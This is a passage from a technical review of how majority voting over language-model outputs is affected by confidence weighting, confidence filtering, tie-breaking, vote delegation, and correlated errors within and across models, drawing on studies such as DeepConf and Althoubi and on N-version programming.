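Weighting alone made almost no difference, but filtering produced both large gains and large losses. Over all 23 combinations of model and test, the plain vote and the vote weighted by mean confidence both averaged 83.0%, while the tail filter averaged 84.5%. A filter based on the first tenth of each output lowered the average to 81.9%, presumably because a model begins by restating the problem and planning.

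The losses partly fit the sharpness condition. On HMMT, a single output from DeepSeek-8B is right 58% of the time and one from GPT-OSS-120B 79% of the time, so the larger model needs a sharper flag. But GPT-OSS-120B gained on AIME 2025, where it is even more accurate, and the much weaker Qwen3-8B lost seven points there. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer. In a contest this small, a few such problems can change the score substantially.

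HMMT has only 30 problems. Averaging over 64 redraws evens out the luck of which outputs a run draws, but it doesn't measure how the filter would do on a different set of 30 problems. If filtering had no real effect and the results on four problems changed, about as many as DeepSeek-8B gained, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of model. Keeping the top 10% of outputs by mean confidence over the whole output raised DeepSeek-8B to 84.3% on HMMT, slightly more than the tail filter did, but cut GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%. The best share of outputs to keep also varies. With the worst-window score, Qwen3-32B did best on HMMT when the filter kept 25% of outputs, while Qwen3-8B did worse on AIME 2025 as the filter removed more outputs.

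Fu and colleagues tested the worst-window filter on all five of their models and four mathematics contests, comparing each method at its best number of outputs. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 of the 20 cases and lowered it in the other 8, with changes ranging from −4.7 to +9.4 points and averaging +1.2. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by at most one point. Without labelled questions to tune on, a designer cannot tell whether keeping the top 10% will help or hurt, and the safer 90% setting has almost no effect.

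### Why filtering changes votes that weighting leaves alone

A formula from Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *PETS*, helps explain the difference. They study how to divide a fixed number of outputs among many questions. Suppose a share $\theta_m$ of a model's outputs give answer $m$, and those outputs have an average confidence of $\mu_m$. With enough outputs, a confidence-weighted vote picks the answer with the largest product

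$$\theta_m\,\mu_m$$

If 50% of outputs give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, the right answer can win only if its average confidence is at least 25% higher. DeepConf's results suggest that these averages rarely differ by that much.

A filter replaces $\mu_m$ with the share of an answer's outputs that pass the cut-off, which can vary much more between answers. Suppose the right outputs score half a standard deviation higher than the wrong ones, and the filter keeps roughly the top tenth. About 16% of the right outputs pass, compared with 7% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 63 votes for the right answer and 33 for the wrong one remain, so the filter reverses the wrong answer's lead, which weighting would have preserved.

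By the same arithmetic, the filter can overturn a correct two-to-one majority if the wrong outputs are more confident by the same half a standard deviation. It magnifies whatever relation between confidence and correctness holds on that question. With hundreds of outputs, losing the filtered votes does little harm in itself, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the correct outputs are the more confident ones.

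### A large test of weighting

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested confidence weights on many more questions. Eight open models from the Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 families each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 outputs. The count of eight includes two Qwen3 models twice, because each ran with its reasoning mode on and off.

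Six of the voting methods each weighted outputs by one score:

- a probe that reads the model's internal activity,
- the entropy of its token probabilities,
- the log-probability of its answer,
- the length of the output,
- the agreement of the output with the others,
- the number of hedging words such as "maybe".

A seventh method combined the other six using a formula fitted on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks. Testing all seven methods with eight models on five benchmarks gives 280 comparisons against plain voting.

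Only five of 280 comparisons between weighted and plain voting were significant at the 5% level, when about 14 would be expected by chance if weighting had no effect. None remained significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. Weighting made little difference because the two methods gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If plain voting was right in the rest of those cases, weighting got about 130 more decisions right, a gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

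This is strong evidence that such weights make little practical difference at eight outputs, but weaker evidence that they make none. The weights changed so few decisions that most of the individual tests were unlikely to detect a small gain. Taubenfeld and colleagues found only a small gain with other models and scores.

Althoubi's test does not refute DeepConf, because it did not include filtering, as Althoubi acknowledges. Filtering was hardly feasible with eight outputs per question, since keeping the top 10% would leave only one, and picking the single most confident output did worse than plain voting in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests. Althoubi and DeepConf both tested weighting without filtering, and both found that it had almost no effect.

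### Good ranking, unchanged decisions

Several of Althoubi's scores had high AUROCs even though they were nearly useless as vote weights. Output length had an AUROC of 0.965 on AMC, a set of competition problems. Models write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong, so length is a good predictor of which problems a model will fail. That does not help when voting between outputs for the same question, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' example of easy and hard questions.

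AUROC over a whole benchmark hides this weakness, because nearly all the pairs of right and wrong outputs that it compares come from different questions. If a benchmark has $N$ questions with the same number of outputs each, and the model is right with probability $p_i$ on question $i$ and $\bar p$ on average, the share of pairs that come from the same question is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{N^2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} \;\le\; \frac1N$$

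A vote needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question. On a benchmark with 500 questions, at most one in 500 of the pairs that AUROC compares tests this. A score could rank those pairs at random, or backwards, and its AUROC would look the same. The score could still be useful to a system that withholds answers, which needs to tell hard questions from easy ones. But an AUROC from a study of withholding is weak evidence of whether the same score would improve a vote.

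Even a score that ranks outputs well within each question helps only when some outputs are right but a wrong answer wins the plain vote. If most outputs are right, the plain vote is enough, and if none are right, no way of counting them can produce the right answer.

Agreement among the outputs was the strongest signal in Althoubi's data, and the fitted formula relied on it most for every model. But a plain vote already uses agreement, so adding it as a weight mostly reinforces the answer that would have won anyway. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the formula ranked answers no better than agreement alone, with an AUROC 0.0003 lower on average.

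Multiple-choice questions create the opposite problem, because a useful score can have a low AUROC. A model sometimes guesses right, and no score computed from its own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knows a share $K = (A-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. Althoubi shows that the AUROC can then be at most

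$$\frac{K}{A} + \frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{A}$$

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. By this formula, it got only 18% right without guessing, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and no confidence score could have an AUROC above 0.735. Its agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor compared with that limit than with a perfect 1. AUROCs from multiple-choice and open-ended tests are therefore not comparable.

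### Scores that mean different things in different models

Althoubi found that when a confidence score is applied to a different model family, its ranking of outputs usually carries over but its scale does not. A formula fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3 had an AUROC of 0.837, close to the 0.870 of Olmo-3's own formula. But its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own formula, so its probabilities were off by about 34 percentage points on average.

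An error of that size makes any method that treats a confidence score as a probability unreliable. Log-odds weights would be badly wrong, and a rule that withholds answers scored below 0.9 would withhold far too many or far too few. DeepConf avoids this problem because it ranks the outputs for each question by confidence and keeps a fixed share, so only their order matters.

Ranking outputs by confidence can also be unreliable. In the fitted formulas for Qwen3-8B, a high answer log-probability counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off (a coefficient of +0.129) and against it when reasoning was on (−0.176). A flag tuned in one mode could therefore discard the better outputs in the other, even though both modes use the same trained parameters. Althoubi suggests that a reasoning model's answer is already fixed before the model writes it down, so the probability at that point measures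 how fixed the answer is rather than whether it is correct.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. Each coefficient comes from one fit without error bars, and Qwen3-32B's was negative in both modes. The formula also includes agreement and length, so a negative coefficient means that a higher score counts against an answer once those are accounted for. A higher score on its own may still be a sign that an answer is right.

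Some scores are also proxies for simpler features, such as output length. Long outputs contain more of every kind of word, including hedging words. Counting hedging words gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, once Althoubi removed the effect of length. For all eight models, the AUROC of length itself was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500.

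### Gains from close votes

The clearest improvements from confidence scores come from questions on which the plain vote is tied or nearly so. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, use confidence only there. They combine three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When no answer has a clear majority, each of the $N$ models reads each output $Y_j$ and computes how probable it finds the text, and the output with the highest average wins:

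$$\text{Score}(Y_j) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_i(Y_j \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, and each log-probability is an average per token. Having every model score every output corrects for some models assigning higher probabilities in general. Scoring a finished text is also much faster than generating one, because a model can process all its tokens in parallel.

With one output per model, using the score instead of chance to break ties raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.0% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 54.5% to 57.9% on six subjects from MMLU. Applying the score to every question, not only the ties, added little or nothing. Taubenfeld and colleagues had also found that breaking ties produced more than half the gain from confidence weighting.

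On GSM8K, using the score to break ties did not make the three models more accurate than one good model. Nine outputs from Qwen2.5-7B alone were right 82.6% of the time, while three outputs from each of the three models reached 76.2% with random tie-breaking and 77.2% with the score. The score recovered about one of the six points lost by bringing in weaker models. The three models beat Qwen2.5-7B when they could read and respond to each other's answers over three rounds, reaching 84.9% with the same number of calls. Agrawal and colleagues also expect the score to help less as the number of outputs grows, because ties become rarer.

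Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, let uncertain voters delegate their votes to others. They drew 128 outputs from the small model Qwen3-1.7B for each of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and split them into 16 groups of eight. Each group backs its most common answer with a share $\alpha$ of its vote and passes the rest to groups whose reasoning is similar. The more a group's eight outputs agree, the larger $\alpha$ is. Groups that receive votes divide them in the same way, until all the votes have been assigned to answers.

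Suppose $k$ of $n$ groups back answer A and a smaller number $m$ back answer B. Let $r = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ be the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the passed-on votes that goes to the other side. If the groups on each side behave alike, the minority wins exactly when

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m$$

In one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer and six backed the right one. The majority kept 29% of its votes and sent 53% of the rest to the right answer, while the minority kept 33% and sent 48% to the wrong one. The left side of the condition is 5.4, which exceeds the lead of 4, so the right answer won. The condition is the same whichever side is right. In an engineering question with seven groups on each side, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent, and the wrong answer won.

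With a fairly good confidence ranking (AUROC 0.705), delegation raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points, from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the 8,099 questions where no answer got at least 12 of the 16 votes, it corrected 366 wrong results and made 185 right ones wrong. No method could have gained more than four points, because on 55% of the questions none of the 16 groups had the right answer.

Part of this gain probably comes from settling ties rather than from confidence. Sakai and colleagues count a tied plain vote as wrong, so any method that settles ties will look better. They also replaced the confidence score with a measure of how varied each group's reasoning was. This measure still produced 1.8 of the 2.2 points gained on the contested questions, although in the philosophy question it was close to 0.5 for every group. A plain vote over all 128 outputs would be a fairer baseline because it would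 have few ties.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Results for self-assessment vary even more between studies. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was the best of four scores in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests. In Sakai and colleagues' tests, it had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The quarter of groups with the highest values were right 32% of the time, compared with 35% for all groups. Averaging the score over the eight outputs in each group raised the AUROC to 0.61. Sakai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the small model and the very random sampling they used, so it may not apply to larger models. It does show that a designer cannot assume a higher score means an answer is more likely to be right.

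*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), by Dharshan Kumaran, concludes that the confidence a model states depends more on how firmly it has settled on an answer than on whether the answer is right. This matches Althoubi's explanation for the reversed log-probabilities. It would also explain DeepConf's losses, since a confidence filter keeps wrong answers that the model has firmly settled on. According to Althoubi, Kumaran's comparison of a model with its reasoning on and off used one response per trial. The comparison therefore doesn't show how stated confidence varies among several outputs for the same question, which a vote depends on.

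### The missing comparison

Fu and colleagues compared filtering, weighting and plain voting on the same outputs, but mostly on contests with few problems. Althoubi used far more questions but did not test filtering. Sakai and colleagues used even more questions but tested only one small model. An experiment could settle whether filtering helps by applying all three methods to the same few hundred outputs per question, on thousands of questions that current models often get wrong.

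The number of questions matters most for detecting a gain in accuracy. If filtering changes the result on 5% of questions and raises accuracy by 1.5 points, about its average gain in DeepConf, an experiment needs about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.2-point gain from weighting that changes 1.5% of results, as in Althoubi's data, would take about 30,000 questions.

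The experimenters would also need to use a separate set of questions to choose the score and the share of outputs to keep, because picking the best of a dozen filters after seeing the results all but guarantees an apparent gain. A control that discards the same number of outputs at random would show how much accuracy is lost just by having fewer votes. They should also report $s$ and $a$ for each question, because a filter that helps on most questions but badly hurts on a few needs a different remedy from one whose score is too weak.

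## Whether the outputs make the same mistakes

A vote can correct an error only if enough of the other outputs avoid it. This is likely when errors are independent, as in most of the calculations so far. Suppose instead that on 3% of yes-or-no questions, all five outputs of an ensemble give the same wrong answer. On the other 97%, each output is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, as in the earlier example of withholding. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

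| Rule | Wrong answers, all errors independent | Wrong answers, 3% shared | Selective accuracy, 3% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 5.8% | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Four of five agree | 0.7% | 3.7% | 95.1% |
| All five agree | 0.03% | 3.03% | 91.3% |

Requiring four votes divides the number of wrong answers by 8.6 when errors are independent, but by only 2.4 with the shared errors, from 8.6% to 3.7% of questions. No threshold reduces wrong answers below 3% of questions, because the shared errors always get all five votes.

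In this example, requiring unanimity makes the given answers slightly less accurate than a plain vote does, because it removes most of the right answers and keeps every shared error. An answer with exactly four votes is right 98.5% of the time, but one with all five is right only 91.3% of the time. If all errors were independent, Sasahara and colleagues' formula would put a unanimous panel's accuracy at 99.9%.

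The outputs agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Each output is right 77.6% of the time overall, so independent errors would produce full agreement on about 28% of questions, but the outputs fully agree on 35%. A mix of easy and hard questions also raises agreement, so Sasahara and colleagues treat excess agreement as evidence of shared errors only after allowing for question difficulty and unequal accuracy.

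### Which errors the flag catches

In this example, the shared errors make up only 13% of the wrong outputs, but they cause 35% of the plain vote's wrong answers and 82% of the wrong answers that pass the four-vote rule. Even if a flag marked the other 87% of wrong outputs, the system would still answer 3% of questions wrongly.

A second flag that marked only the shared errors would miss 87% of the wrong outputs. Discarding the flagged outputs would leave none on the affected questions, so the system would have to withhold an answer. Under the four-vote rule, wrong answers would fall from 3.7% to 0.65% of questions. With plain voting, the first flag is still better, at 3.0% wrong answers against 5.6%, but the second reduces wrong answers much more in a system that can withhold. Detection rates and AUROC count every wrong output equally, so the first flag would score higher on both.

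Often only some of the outputs share a mistake, and discarding flagged outputs can then change which answer wins the vote. If five of nine outputs are right and the other four repeat the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 5 to 4. But if the flag marks the three least confident outputs and all three are right, discarding them makes the right answer lose 2 to 4. If instead four outputs are right, five repeat a mistake, and the flag marks three of those five, discarding them changes the result for the right answer from a 4 to 5 loss to a 4 to 2 win.

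The first reversal requires a shared mistake. If the four wrong outputs had all given different answers, the right answer would have kept two votes after the filter, against one for each wrong answer.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people write separate programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, both fail on only one in a million. Engineers also used disagreement as a reason to withhold output. For example, the Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed by too much.

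Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were instructed not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

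The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million inputs would have been about one in 5,000. The analysis rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

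A likely reason is that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. The programmers went wrong on the same inputs without copying from one another, so having different developers is not enough to keep the models in an AI ensemble from making the same mistakes.

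The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. It also counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, so programs that failed together did not necessarily make the same wrong launch decision. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no feasible experiment can establish that versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply.

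### When one model repeats its own mistakes

Outputs from one model come from the same training and the same parameters, so a misconception can appear in many of them. Althoubi, whose tests of confidence weighting appeared earlier, also measured how often wrong outputs coincide. For a question with $n$ wrong outputs, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the *collision index* is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

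The index is the probability that two wrong outputs picked at random give the same answer. If five outputs are wrong, and three give 12 and two give 15, the index is $(3\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1)/(5\cdot 4) = 0.4$. It would be 1 if all five agreed and 0 if they all differed.

Althoubi compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning modes on and off, which rules out differences in training and size. In all ten comparisons, the index was higher with reasoning on:

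| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning also makes the models more accurate, so the errors that remain come from different, probably harder questions. Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in all nine cases with enough questions, by a median of 0.12. The evidence comes from only two related models, and several of the ten differences, taken individually, are consistent with no change.

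Reasoning models make fewer errors, but those that remain are more concentrated and so harder for a vote to remove. Voting was no less useful overall, because there were fewer questions on which it could go wrong. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the outputs right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, going from one output to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

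In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its most probable output. They tested *semantic entropy*, a detector that groups outputs by meaning and flags a question when the outputs spread over many groups. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors, where it did worse than chance (0.5) in six of eight tests.

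By definition, errors that never vary have the lowest possible entropy. Some right answers vary a little, so the detector ranks them as more likely to be wrong than those errors. Any flag based on agreement has the same weakness, and larger models do not solve the problem. On SciQ, a set of science questions, varying errors fell sharply as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

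A second model can find some of these errors. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on the answering model's internal activity. It detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. They then had another model read the answer and added a probe on that model's activity, which raised the range to 0.81 to 0.93. This suggests that the best flags for shared errors come from outside the model that makes them.

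### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 outputs for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A vote among the outputs was less likely to be right than a single output on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

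The two results are compatible because voting helps a lot on some questions and hurts a little on many. If 20% of a question's outputs are right and most of the rest share one wrong answer, a large vote is almost 20 points less accurate than a single output. If 40% are right and the wrong answers scatter, the vote is almost 60 points more accurate. A designer needs a flag that separates these two kinds of question, and agreement among outputs did so poorly. On the questions where Qwen's outputs agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, which was lower than on the questions where its outputs agreed least.

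Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common answer among eight outputs when at least six agreed, and otherwise voting over all 64. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. This result was almost certain, because when six of eight outputs agree, a vote over 64 nearly always picks the same answer. The rule can therefore save computation, but it rarely changes the result.

Althoubi proposes that reasoning leads errors to fall on the same wrong answers, which makes agreement a poor sign of correctness. This cannot fully explain Bahuguna's result, since neither model was a reasoning model. That result also comes from two small models on one difficult benchmark, and Llama's single outputs were barely more accurate than guessing among four options.

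Confidence in the final answer did not help either. In a new set of Qwen outputs, when an answer differed from the most common one, the model had typically assigned it hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next option. The answer seems to be fixed by the time the model states it, as Althoubi suggested of reasoning models.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 outputs from three OpenAI models on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, with 50 outputs per question in each run. More agreement went with more correct answers, but only weakly. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

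GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent outputs, but this consistency brought no gain in accuracy. On 77% of GPQA entries, at least 80% of its outputs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. When GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step, the answer was wrong on 28% of the entries where its outputs reached the same level of agreement. A rule that accepts any answer with at least 80% agreement would therefore have very different error rates for two models from the same family.

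Students on a university course produced these outputs with their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller model did, without being more accurate. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the problem. According to Althoubi, shuffling the options in Ding's control experiment cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement reflected a preference for certain answer positions.

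### Whether different models make different mistakes

If the errors come from one model's habits, the obvious remedy is to add other models, but early results were discouraging. In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) combined GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and smaller language models to classify financial news. They found that voting brought almost no gain and concluded that the models were not independent. That conclusion does not follow from the result alone, because weaker models can cancel the benefit of a vote even when errors are independent, as in the earlier example of three outputs at 0.9 and two at 0.6.

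Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors directly. They took pairs of models and counted how often both gave the same answer when both were wrong:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

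Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, a rise of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. If this pattern has continued, a vote is least likely to correct the mistakes of the most accurate models.

Random choice is a low baseline, though. Test writers choose tempting wrong options, and an error in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share a mistake. These figures show that wrong answers coincide, which is what matters for a vote, but not that the models reason alike.

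Tan and colleagues' figures look much more favourable than Kim and colleagues'. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error in every sample on only 9.6%. But the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, used questions without a short list of options, and required the second model to repeat the error every time. A second model can therefore be a useful check on the first even if the two usually agree when both are wrong.

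Panels of AI judges are a common use of several models, and researchers often summarize their independence with one number. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges always err on the same questions. The number of *effective votes* for $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

This is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by chance as much as the panel's average does. It cannot exceed $1/\bar\phi$, no matter how many judges are on the panel.

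*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one dataset and worse by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped, even when the researcher used the right answers to set the weights.

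Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the researcher deliberately included items on which people disagreed. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, half of the confusions came from choosing "contradiction" too readily. The judges seem to have understood that label differently from the people, which a clearer instruction might correct.

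Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges on the same kind of task still provided only about two effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of several judges and found no clear gain over the most accurate judge on any of seven panels.

But a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product information for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it beat every individual judge. Average correlation is also a poor guide to close votes, the only ones that an extra judge can change. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a new source of evidence can be very useful on a small group of questions with close votes while hardly affecting the number of effective votes.

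### When another model is worth adding

*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for mixing models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. A panel of models from different companies, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved the same problem without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer decided which candidate to return. The table compares this method with taking the most common answer among the 12 candidates. The column "Any candidate right" shows how often at least one of the 12 was right, which is the highest accuracy any method of choosing among them could reach.

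| Benchmark | Most common candidate | Panel's choice | Any candidate right | Whole panel shares a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The panel helped a great deal on the mathematics contests, where a wrong answer can be almost any number. It helped much less on multiple-choice questions, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond could be due to chance. Finding no shared mistakes on AIME is weak evidence that models never make them there, since a true rate of nearly 10% could still produce none in 30 problems. Part of the gain may come from the other panel members being better at these problems than Qwen3-235B. But when Liu matched the models' accuracy, those with less correlated errors still did better.

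Liu separates two ways in which models can fail together. They can be wrong on the same questions, which the correlation $\rho$ measures, and they can then choose the same wrong answer. If $s$ is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer and $a$ is the average accuracy, the probability that all $M$ models share that error is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac1\rho - 1$$

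where the product is the probability that all $M$ are wrong. For four models with accuracy 0.8 and a correlation of 0.4, all four are wrong on 5% of questions, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. With $s = 0.5$, they share the tempting answer on only 0.3% of questions. With $s = 0.9$, they share it on 3.3%. Correlated errors therefore do much less damage when the wrong answers scatter.

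Mixing models brings their errors closest to independence when the models have different weaknesses and similar accuracy, and when there are many possible wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, so the first two conditions are hard to meet together. Liu found no gain over the strongest model when the models' abilities were very unequal.

The earlier rule for adding a weaker pair to a vote shows how correlation raises the cost. It assumed that the two newcomers erred independently. If each is right with probability $q$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are right with probability $q^2 + \rho q(1-q)$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-q)^2 + \rho q(1-q)$. Correlation adds the same amount to each. But among good outputs, the right answer leads by one vote more often than it trails by one, so the pair has more correct results to spoil than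 wrong ones to repair. The change in accuracy becomes

$$\Delta = \binom{n}{m} p^m(1-p)^m\left[(1-p)q^2 - p(1-q)^2 - (2p-1)\,\rho\, q(1-q)\right]$$

Adding two outputs with accuracy 0.75 to three with accuracy 0.8 raised the vote's accuracy by 3 points when all errors were independent. *SynthAVE* measured an average correlation of 0.34 between judges from different families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. If the two added outputs are correlated that strongly with each other, the gain shrinks to 1.2 points for different families and 0.1 points for the same family. Above a correlation of 0.56, adding them makes the vote less accurate. These figures are still optimistic because they assume that the added outputs' errors are independent of the original three's.

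Replacing members of an ensemble can improve its accuracy even when adding members doesn't. Suppose three outputs, each right 80% of the time, always make the same mistakes. Their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Adding two independent outputs, each right 75% of the time, changes nothing because the original three always outvote them. If the two new outputs replace two of the original three instead, accuracy rises to 86%. Real panels also seem to have some room to improve through replacement. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports that swapping one or two members was enough to raise both a panel's accuracy and its independence.

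### Comparing flagged and unflagged errors

Nearly all of these studies measure shared errors among all the outputs, but the case for discarding flagged outputs depends on whether they share errors more often than unflagged ones. If they do, discarding them removes the most harmful votes; otherwise, the wrong votes that remain may agree with one another more often. Meyerson and colleagues found fewer coinciding errors after their format and length checks, but that result covers only one kind of flag on one puzzle.

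In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Yi Liu (2026) asks a model each yes-or-no question twice and counts how often exactly one output is right and how often both are wrong. A vote over three outputs is certain to beat one output on average if exactly one is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. For example, if a model gets 720 of 1,000 questions right both times, 160 right once and 120 wrong both times, its accuracy is 80%, but a vote might not help because 160 is less than twice 120. The guarantee requires the two outputs to be independent on any given question, and small samples add some uncertainty.

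To test a flag, an experimenter would need more outputs per question, so that there are enough pairs of wrong outputs among both the flagged and the unflagged. They could then compare the collision index among unflagged wrong outputs with the index among all wrong outputs on the same questions, to see whether discarding flagged outputs makes the remaining mistakes more or less likely to match. They would also have to count the right outputs the flag removes on those questions, since right outputs marked uncertain caused the 5 to 4 reversal.

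Althoubi released records of all 74,944 outputs, with each output's graded answer and confidence scores, so anyone could make a first comparison without running a model. Finding enough shared errors in strong models is harder. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave two or more wrong outputs on only 25 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, so a convincing test would need many more questions that the model often gets wrong.

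## What replaces a discarded output, and at what cost

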